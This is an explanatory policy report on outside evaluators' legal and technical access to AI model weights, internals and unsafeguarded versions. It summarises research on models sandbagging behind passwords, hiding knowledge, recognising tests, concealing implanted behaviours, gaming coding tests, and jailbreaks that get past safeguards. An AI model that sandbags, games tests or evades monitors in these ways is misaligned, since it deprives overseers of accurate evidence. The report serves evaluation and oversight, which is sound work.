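# Legal rights of AI evaluators to access model weights, internals and versions without safeguards

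## What access an outside evaluator needs, and who can demand it

Evaluator access is permission for people outside an AI company to examine its models. It can be limited to sending a model questions before its release, or it can extend to retraining the model, looking at its inner workings, reading the company's test records, or running a copy from which the company has removed the safety measures. For years outsiders had such access only where a developer chose to grant it. The European Union has since given a public authority the power to demand it, and Illinois has passed a law requiring annual outside audits of the largest developers from 2028.

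Under a rule that grants only shallow access, an evaluator can miss a dangerous ability, but deeper access means handling material that is valuable to competitors and harmful if misused. This includes the model itself, copies of it that refuse nothing, and notes on how its safeguards fail.

### How a model becomes a product

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input text into an output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software measures the error. It then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced that error. These directions of change are called gradients. The software adjusts every weight slightly according to its gradient and repeats the process over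 trillions of fragments.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, among other things. This stage can matter a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index.

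During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data. As the model runs, it computes activations, which pass from one layer of the network to the next, and logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next fragment of text. The weights, activations and logits together make up the model's internals.

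Developers add safeguards at two points. In the second stage of training, they train the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This refusal training changes the weights, but it affects how the model responds to a request much more than what the model is able to do. Later, developers add filters outside the model. These are usually smaller models, called classifiers, that check inputs and outputs and block some of them. A version without safeguards lacks the refusal training, the filters, or both. A helpful-only model is one that the developer trained to follow instructions but gave no refusal training.

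The public product can therefore differ a good deal from the model underneath. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A tester who asked Fable 5 hacking questions that month might have been measuring Opus 4.8 without knowing it. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. The current versions of Fable and Mythos also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

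Evaluators test models without safeguards when they can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the aim was to see what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. In later tests, also with safeguards disabled, the same model and its successor broke into a simulated, well-secured company network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that these results do not reflect public deployment. That caution is fair, but testing the safeguarded product has a limit too. It shows what an ordinary user can get today, but gives little idea of what someone could get by stealing the weights or finding a way around the filters. Lawmakers writing rules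 on access have to decide which of these they want evaluators to measure.

### Evaluators and auditors

Proposals for outside scrutiny of AI go by a confusing number of names. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover audits of particular uses, organisations that certify models, government approval before release, and outsiders stationed inside AI companies.

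The most important distinction for access is between evaluators and auditors. An evaluator, such as AISI, tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. An auditor checks whether a developer complies with a law or with its own published rules, and may never use the model itself. The Illinois auditor is of this second type, since its job is to examine the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the state's act. A mandated evaluator is an outsider of either type whose work a law requires or a public authority has ordered.

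*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that combine "evaluation" and "verification". It uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of models and of the organisations behind them, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of training computation. Buck, in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, finds the combination odd. He separates "fact generation", such as the dangerous-capability tests of AISI and the nonprofit METR, from "evidence analysis", such as METR's review of a risk report that Anthropic had written. He argues that the two require different skills and doubts that the same organisation should do both.

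He is probably right about the skills, but the distinction is harder to maintain for access. Suppose a developer promises in its published rules that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that the company ran a test and recorded a result. To check whether the result is right, someone has to attack the filters. A law that provides for auditors but doesn't address access to the model leaves them to trust the company's result.

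### What a right of access consists of

Access has several parts, and an evaluator can have enough of one but too little of another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on evaluations, also covers the computing power and money available to the evaluator. A legal right to access also needs terms on security and on what happens if a developer refuses.

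The version an evaluator gets might be the public product, the same model with its filters off, a helpful-only model, or a checkpoint from partway through training. Developers also deploy some models internally, for their own staff, before releasing them or without ever doing so. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may keep certain dangerous systems in-house, or give only some customers versions with fewer guardrails. A right of access that covers only released products would miss both.

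Access to a model has three levels of depth. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited extras such as the probabilities behind each output, some activations, or fine-tuning through an interface. White-box access lets the evaluator fully inspect and alter the internals, whether or not it holds a copy of the weights. Depth is independent of which version of the model the evaluator can use. Charnock and colleagues class queries to a helpful-only model, which refuses nothing, as black-box access because the evaluator may still see only its answers.

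When a model fails a dangerous task, it may be unable to do it, or the tester may not have found the right way to ask. Deeper access gives the evaluator more ways to attempt elicitation, which is the effort to bring out the model's best performance. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect deeper access to lead to fewer false negatives, which are dangerous capabilities that testing misses. They also expect fewer false positives, because an evaluator with more time and context can rerun a doubtful test.

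Charnock and colleagues sort the information an evaluator could be given into training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's internal test results, and its safety measures. Even a small item can change how an evaluator interprets a result. For example, an evaluator who sees the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before every conversation, can tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it was unable to or because the prompt told it not to.

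Access before release is more useful than access after it, because a bad finding can still change the decision to release. Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week.

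**Security conditions** determine where the weights stay, who may see what, and what the evaluator may take away. Under structured access, the evaluator works through a controlled interface or at a controlled site, and the weights remain with the developer. Other industries use confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Such measures are meant to prevent misuse and leaks. In an extreme case, an evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think such safeguards can probably contain the risk.

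Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have the audit done, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). If a developer refuses access to an evaluator working under a private agreement, the evaluator can complain or withdraw, though the agreement may restrict complaints.

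### Who can hold it

Public authorities that can compel access are in the strongest position. The main example is the European Commission, which can request access to a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that does not give access.

Laws or codes require developers to engage some outside evaluators, such as the auditors in Illinois and the evaluators to whom signatories of the EU Code promise "appropriate" access. These evaluators have a limited claim to access because the duty to engage them rests on the developer, which normally also chooses them and negotiates the terms. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the act, so an auditor denied a record by the developer cannot sue under it.

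Some outside evaluators get access through a voluntary agreement with the developer, but Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessment relies on public information and public products. Developers that give more access typically use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a supporting role for outside assessors, such as confirming that a developer's own tests measure what they should.

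Voluntary access can still be extensive. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a plan to station evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. That may well be more than a compliance auditor would see, but it depends on Anthropic's continued willingness. An evaluator's power to insist on access depends on the legal basis for that access, not on whether the evaluator is public or private, so a government institute that tests a model under an agreement has no more power to insist than a nonprofit in the same position.

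### Which developers the rules cover

Few AI companies fall under any of these duties. Lawmakers wanted to reach only the most capable models, and they mostly used training compute, the number of elementary arithmetic operations used in training, as a proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations or more belongs to its most capable class, systemic-risk models. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 10^26. The heavier duties in those states fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Levi and colleagues note that New York also requires the compute to have cost more than $100 million.

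A common rule of thumb gives a feel for these numbers. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 500 billion weights, all of them in use for every fragment, and 15 trillion fragments of training text would need

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

The EU would presume that such a model poses systemic risk, but the three states would not count it as a frontier model.

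Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only as a first filter, to identify models that warrant notification duties and closer scrutiny such as evaluations. It also advises regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as computing gets cheaper and more models exceed them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to raise such thresholds over time or cope with a large number of qualifying models. Better training methods also let very capable models stay below the thresholds. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude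 models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

This second problem looks more serious for access, because a law that does not cover a frontier model gives nobody a right to examine it. Anthropic has reached the same conclusion, and since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. He puts leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile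 with what Anthropic disclosed a few days later, and a revenue minimum like the one in the state laws would exempt most small firms anyway.

Brundage and colleagues would drop compute from the definition of a frontier system and include any general-purpose system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This definition tracks risk more closely, but someone has to test a model before anyone can tell whether the rules apply to it. A developer planning a training run therefore could not be sure whether the resulting model would be covered.

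## What queries, fine-tuning and model internals each reveal

Queries can show that an AI system has a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can guarantee that it has none. An evaluator who can also access the weights, activations and gradients can attack the model more efficiently, look for knowledge it doesn't express, and retrain it to see what resurfaces. When Google lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite.

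Much of the current case for deeper access, including that of Charnock and colleagues, goes back to this paper. It surveys techniques but reports no experiments comparing levels of access. Researchers have since run several such experiments, and the results support some kinds of deeper access much more strongly than others.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because the results concern the actual system, the method works on any design, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. It does not settle when an evaluator needs deeper access.

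Charnock and colleagues sort the main methods by depth. In terms of what an evaluator puts in and gets out, they compare like this:

| Method | Depth | What goes in | What comes out | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Black-box | Prompts | Answers | Does the model do this, and how often? |
| Raw reasoning traces | Black-box | Prompts | The model's written reasoning | Did the model fail, or did it hold back? |
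| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | A prompt and a fixed output | The chance of exactly that output | How likely is an answer that has never come up? |
| Logits | Grey-box | A prompt | A raw score for every possible next fragment | How close is the model to answering differently? |
| Fine-tuning | Grey-box | Training examples | An altered model to query again | What could the model do after a little retraining? |
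| Activations | Grey-box if partial, white-box if full | Prompts, or changes to the activations | The values passing between layers | Does the model represent something it doesn't say? |
| Gradients | White-box | A prompt and a target output | The small changes that would make the target likelier | What would push the model towards that output? |
| Custom loss function | White-box | Training data and a scoring rule | An altered model to query again | Can training with a specific aim expose a hidden behaviour? |

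Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access. A law that grants "grey-box access" without listing methods would therefore leave room for dispute over whether it covers fine-tuning, one of the most useful methods.

### Sampling and written reasoning

A model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. To test for a harmful behaviour, an evaluator sends many prompts and counts the harmful answers. One harmful answer shows that the behaviour exists, but a long run of harmless ones is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

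Suppose the behaviour turns up with probability p in each answer, independently of the others. The chance of seeing it in none of n answers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean answers, the evaluator can exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 330. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers, and 1 in a million takes three million. Such low rates matter for a popular product, because at ten million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means a thousand failures. Charnock and colleagues note that the rate limits on commercial interfaces may prevent statistically significant results, so a right to query a model is of little use without a large quota.

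Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the grader catches every harmful answer. If the grader misses half, the evaluator needs 60,000 answers instead of 30,000. The bound also holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. Someone trying to break the model will send different prompts, and an evaluator can't try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible texts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe.

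Black-box access can also include the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When a model fails at a dangerous task, this text may show whether it got stuck or decided against trying. The text helps only if the model writes down what matters, and that assumption is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful techniques for monitoring AI systems could degrade as AI develops. If a law treats black-box access as sufficient because it includes written reasoning, that access may therefore reveal less to evaluators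 each year.

### Probabilities and logits

Log-probabilities let an evaluator measure directly how likely a rare output is. A model assigns a probability to each fragment of text given everything before it, and the probability of a whole output is the product of these. If a harmful sentence has ten fragments, each with a probability of 0.4, the model would produce exactly that sentence with a probability of 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500. The evaluator can calculate this from a single pass through the model, whereas it would have to sample thousands of answers, on average, to see the sentence once.

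But this is the probability of one wording. If a hundred different wordings of the same harmful instructions were each that likely, the model would give one of them about 1% of the time. An evaluator can add up the probabilities of the wordings it has thought of to get a lower bound on the rate of the behaviour. The 3/n rule complements this by giving an upper bound for a behaviour that never appeared in sampling. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer depends on that reasoning, so the evaluator has to average over many reasoning traces, which brings back some of the computation that sampling requires.

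For ordinary capability tests, log-probabilities mostly make the results more precise. A single sampled answer to a multiple-choice question shows whether the model was right that time. The log-probabilities might show that the model gives the right option a 62% chance, so the evaluator needs fewer repeats for a reliable score.

The model computes these probabilities from its logits. A gap of 9.2 between two logits makes one fragment about 10,000 times as likely as the other, since e^9.2 is roughly 10,000. If an interface returns log-probabilities for only the few most likely fragments, the full set of logits adds the rest, including the opening of an answer that the model almost never gives. An evaluator can use this to see how close the model was to answering when it refused. Log-probabilities can also reveal a model's size and architecture, so sharing them has a drawback for the developer.

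A developer who wants to mislead evaluators could distort either kind of score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities by imitating a weaker model. Copying the weaker model's probabilities as well as its answers helped these models escape black-box detection.

### Fine-tuning

The strongest experimental evidence for giving evaluators more than query access concerns fine-tuning. If a dangerous ability appears after very little extra training, the model probably had it already. Evaluators must be able to choose the training data themselves, because an interface that screens out harmful examples would block many of these tests.

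Che and colleagues compared this approach with attacks through prompts. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and used eight "unlearning" methods meant to remove its knowledge of biology that could help with weapons, while leaving its other abilities intact. They saved several versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations.

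The original model scored 70% on the biology test, where guessing would score about 25%. The unlearning method that best balanced removing this knowledge with preserving general ability lowered the score to 26%. The best input attack raised it to only 28%, which would have reassured an evaluator limited to prompts, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Only one method kept the score below 40% under every attack, and its models could barely write fluent text.

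Across the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models as input attacks that AISI had developed and most of the research team could not see. Some of the training text came from biology papers, but it seems unlikely that fine-tuning simply taught the models biology, because no run used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining individual neurons in models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

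Che and colleagues compared changing the prompt with changing the model. This is not quite the same as comparing black-box with white-box access, because two of their five input attacks used gradients. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as needing only grey-box access, so a law could probably secure most of the benefit Che and colleagues found without giving the evaluator full access to the model's internals.

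The meaning of a fine-tuning result depends on who else could fine-tune the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, the 66% is close to what a malicious user could get. If users can only prompt the model, it is a cautious, perhaps overly cautious, estimate of what some future prompt might bring out. Che and colleagues warn that attacks that alter the model may work by different mechanisms from attacks through prompts, and they tested only models derived from one small model.

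*TamperBench* (2026) provides standard attacks, defences and scoring for this kind of test. It measures both harmfulness and general ability after tampering, because an attack that removes a model's refusals but ruins its competence creates little danger. Shared methods would make it easier to compare different evaluators' results.

Developers use unlearning openly. Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied a harder case called sandbagging, in which a model underperforms in tests while appearing to try. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two scored well only when the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to attract false suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

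The team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbagging. With a further 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it got two right, which is still worse than guessing. One team and five models are too small a sample to measure how much fine-tuning helps.

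Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The honest models sometimes improved as well, so a higher score after training did not show which models had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to decide whether a developer cheated, but it hardly matters to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, because the score after training is the one to report.

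The demonstration had to come from the same test, because training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not reliably expose sandbagging. An evaluator therefore needs its own correct answers in each area it tests. Models that sandbag for their own reasons may also be harder to unlock than models locked with a password.

### Activations and gradients

Activations may reveal information that a model represents but leaves out of its answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) describe a model that had information about the user's gender but had learned to conceal it. When asked directly, it answered that it didn't have this information, but its activations carried a strong signal for "female". They chose this example for its clarity, so it shows that the method can work, but not how often it does.

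For every fragment of text, Llama 3.3 70B passes 8,192 numbers through each of its 80 layers, and evaluators can't interpret these raw activations without tools. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples to recognise a property such as deception. In the sandbagging experiment, a deception probe correctly identified one sandbagger on many tasks, which made it much more effective than the black-box methods. But it also wrongly flagged honest models when they used double negatives, and the team had no good way to decide when to trust it.

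Sparse autoencoders split activations into a large set of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses derivatives of the kind that make up gradients to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. Both faults are reasons for an evaluator not to trust a single readout without checking it.

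*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that describes activations in sentences. The researchers train two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the description must contain. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, auditors used this tool to find cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

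Evaluators can't easily tell from prompts alone whether a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. If it does, its answers to an evaluator aren't a reliable guide to its behaviour in practice, which weakens one argument for black-box testing.

However, the training process doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by independent methods. Building the tool also requires trainable copies of the model. An evaluator who receives only a stream of activations would have to borrow the tool from the developer and trust that it works.

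Casper and colleagues hoped that internals would eventually provide evidence that a model lacks a particular failure, as well as leads to investigate. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model flatters users by echoing their politics, and test conversations turn up no examples. It would be much better evidence that the model doesn't do this if no classifier could tell from its internals whether the user was conservative or liberal. A thorough understanding of the model's calculations could support similar conclusions about many other failures.

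That hope remains largely unfulfilled. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had turned from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says a full account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. A law shouldn't expect outside evaluators to certify a model as safe from its internals if the developers' own specialists can't yet do so.

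A more immediate use of gradients is to guide the search for failures. The evaluator names a target output, and the gradient shows which small changes to the input would make it more likely. This works extremely well for images, because pixels can change gradually. Text is made of separate words and word fragments, so the gradient can only indicate which replacements to try. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods, including writing prompts by hand, are competitive with gradient searches on language models. But gradient searches find different failures, often triggered by nonsensical-looking strings that no human tester would think of.

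Evaluators without access to a model's gradients can get some of this benefit indirectly. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on open models, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones. Direct access lets evaluators search the closed model itself and avoid attacks that work only on open models.

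An evaluator with full access can also change a model's activations while it runs. Che and colleagues found that the success of these attacks correlated with the success of attacks through prompts. When they added tampering results to a statistical forecast of a model's worst response to prompts, the correlation between forecast and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement is modest, but it applies even to models that users will reach only through prompts.

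A custom loss function lets an evaluator choose what training optimises. The loss is the rule that scores the model's errors, and in ordinary fine-tuning it is fixed to measure how far the model's outputs are from the supplied examples. An evaluator who can write the rule could train for one behaviour while penalising any drop in general ability. Charnock and colleagues expect this to help in the search for hidden behaviours. The case for it is so far weaker than for plain fine-tuning, which produced the most striking results in both large experiments.

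### Where deeper access has not helped

Charnock and colleagues write that white-box access "enables the most accurate evaluations". The most direct test of that claim so far, *AuditBench* (2026), gave a less favourable result. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of praising only Anthropic researchers. They implanted the behaviours by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

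An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best sets of tools were all black-box and reached between 52% and 58%. In these, a second model wrote many varied prompts that queried the target in unusual ways, such as supplying the first words of its reply or giving it raw text to continue.

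White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models. They made almost no difference on some others, and they did slightly worse than chat on the models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which changed activations to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent spent its time on false leads.

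White-box tools helped more in some individual cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific legislation came up. In the easiest group, the agent found this in one of 16 runs using chat and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, which had pointed it towards AI policy. It found this in 14 runs using another white-box tool, which gives verbal answers to questions about activations, and in 15 using the best black-box tools.

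The agent often had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated at programming by writing code that passed the specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A skilled human or a stronger agent might have made the connection. The agent, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, and they expect the gap between good evidence and good conclusions to narrow as agents improve.

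These results are also limited as evidence about white-box access for other reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well an agent finds strange behaviour and did not include fine-tuning among its tools, while Che and colleagues tested how well attacks recover a dangerous ability. The advantage of the black-box tools came mostly from models trained on documents, where having the model continue raw text is a natural way to draw out the training material. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

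White-box tools have improved since then. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using their method, which describes activations in text, outperformed agents with other tools on an automated auditing test. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original helps an auditor find what the fine-tuning added. That method needs the weights of both versions, so an auditor with a right to inspect only the finished model could not use it.

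An evaluator with limited time and skill does not always benefit from deeper access. Fine-tuning most deserves a place in any serious test of dangerous capabilities. Activations are most useful when evaluators have reason to think that a model conceals something or recognises tests, and that reason is getting stronger as models' written reasoning becomes less informative.

The successful black-box tools in *AuditBench* needed control over all the text the model receives, including the start of its own reply, which a plain chat window doesn't offer. A law that promises "black-box access" but lets the developer choose the interface could therefore leave the evaluator with the 35.5% version.

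White-box tools also take time to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues found the tools' raw output too long and noisy for the agent to use. The tools helped only after the researchers refined them on 12 models set aside for that purpose. An outside evaluator with a week before release and no practice models might learn little even with full access to a model's internals.

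## Testing versions without safeguards

A test of a released product doesn't separate the model's ability from the strength of its safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic ran cyberattack tests on Claude Fable 5 with its classifiers set to block responses, and Fable made no progress. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic described its cybersecurity capabilities as the strongest of any model in the world. An evaluator who could test only Fable would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

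A refusal isn't evidence of inability either. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, and that trying again was enough to get past the refusals. Refusals can also make a stronger model look weaker. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use tricks meant to get past safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A tester who counted refusals as failures would rank Astra far below Sol, yet on AISI's hardest hacking test Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none.

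Charnock and colleagues point out that some developers report only results with safeguards applied. These developers' models then look less dangerous than they might be once someone finds a jailbreak.

### Four versions that are easily confused

"Without safeguards" can refer to a checkpoint, a helpful-only model, the released model with its filters off, or a model fine-tuned to stop refusing requests.

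A **checkpoint** from partway through training may have had little refusal training, and the developer can still act on what evaluators find. A base model, the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, has had no refusal training. But it also hasn't had the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to carry out long tasks, so it can be much less capable than the finished product.

Tests on even a late checkpoint can give a misleading picture of the released model. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that gap could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had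 done. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that evaluators test something too different from the product. Evaluators can reduce this problem by repeating their main tests on the final candidate.

A **helpful-only model** is usually the best choice for measuring a dangerous ability because it does not refuse requests, although it may still sandbag (deliberately underperform). It is a poor guide to how the released product behaves. For example, it may not show whether the released model deceives its users, because the training it lacks may affect that behavior.

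The released model with its filters off has the same weights as the product, so testing it shows what someone would get after getting past the filters. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, so a low score may partly reflect refusals. Evaluators who use this version should report refusals separately from failed attempts.

An evaluator with fine-tuning access can make a **model fine-tuned to stop refusing** without waiting for the developer to supply one. This comes closest to what someone could do with stolen or published weights. But clumsy fine-tuning can damage the model's general ability, which again makes a low score hard to interpret.

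The first three of these need only black-box access, so a developer can provide them without revealing any internals. For these versions, the wording of a rule matters more than the depth of access. If a law requires a version "without safeguards", a developer could switch off the filters, leave the refusal training in place and claim to have complied. The EU Code of Practice comes closer to preventing this by referring to versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

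### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Evaluators need two separate tests. A capability test measures what the model can do with as few safeguards as possible. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get the same help from the deployed product, with every filter running. It makes sense to test capability first, because if a model can't carry out a dangerous task even when nothing stops it, the strength of its safeguards against that task hardly matters. If it can, someone has to test those safeguards by trying to get past them.

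AISI tested both for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic also had outsiders attack Fable 5's safeguards. In over 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a public bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across many kinds of request). One outside partner sent single harmful cyber requests, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief first testing window. These results show how much a safeguard test depends on the attacker's skill, so a model's refusal of every request that uses known techniques is weak evidence about what a determined expert could do.

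Refusal rates are also easy to misread. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra means that 8.5% of the jailbreak requests got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once may fail every time. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious with accounts that it considers higher risk. And completing a cyberattack may require hundreds of steps to go unblocked, not just a single answer. It would be more useful to measure how much time and skill an attacker needs, and how likely the developer is to notice. Anthropic describes a similar aim. It thinks that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it tries to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

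Some kinds of extra access also help evaluators test safeguards. Charnock and colleagues list seeing how the classifiers respond to each prompt and, at the deepest level of access, testing the classifiers separately from the model. An evaluator who can switch the classifiers on and off can also estimate how much protection they add beyond that of refusal training.

### The December 2026 cyber-range test

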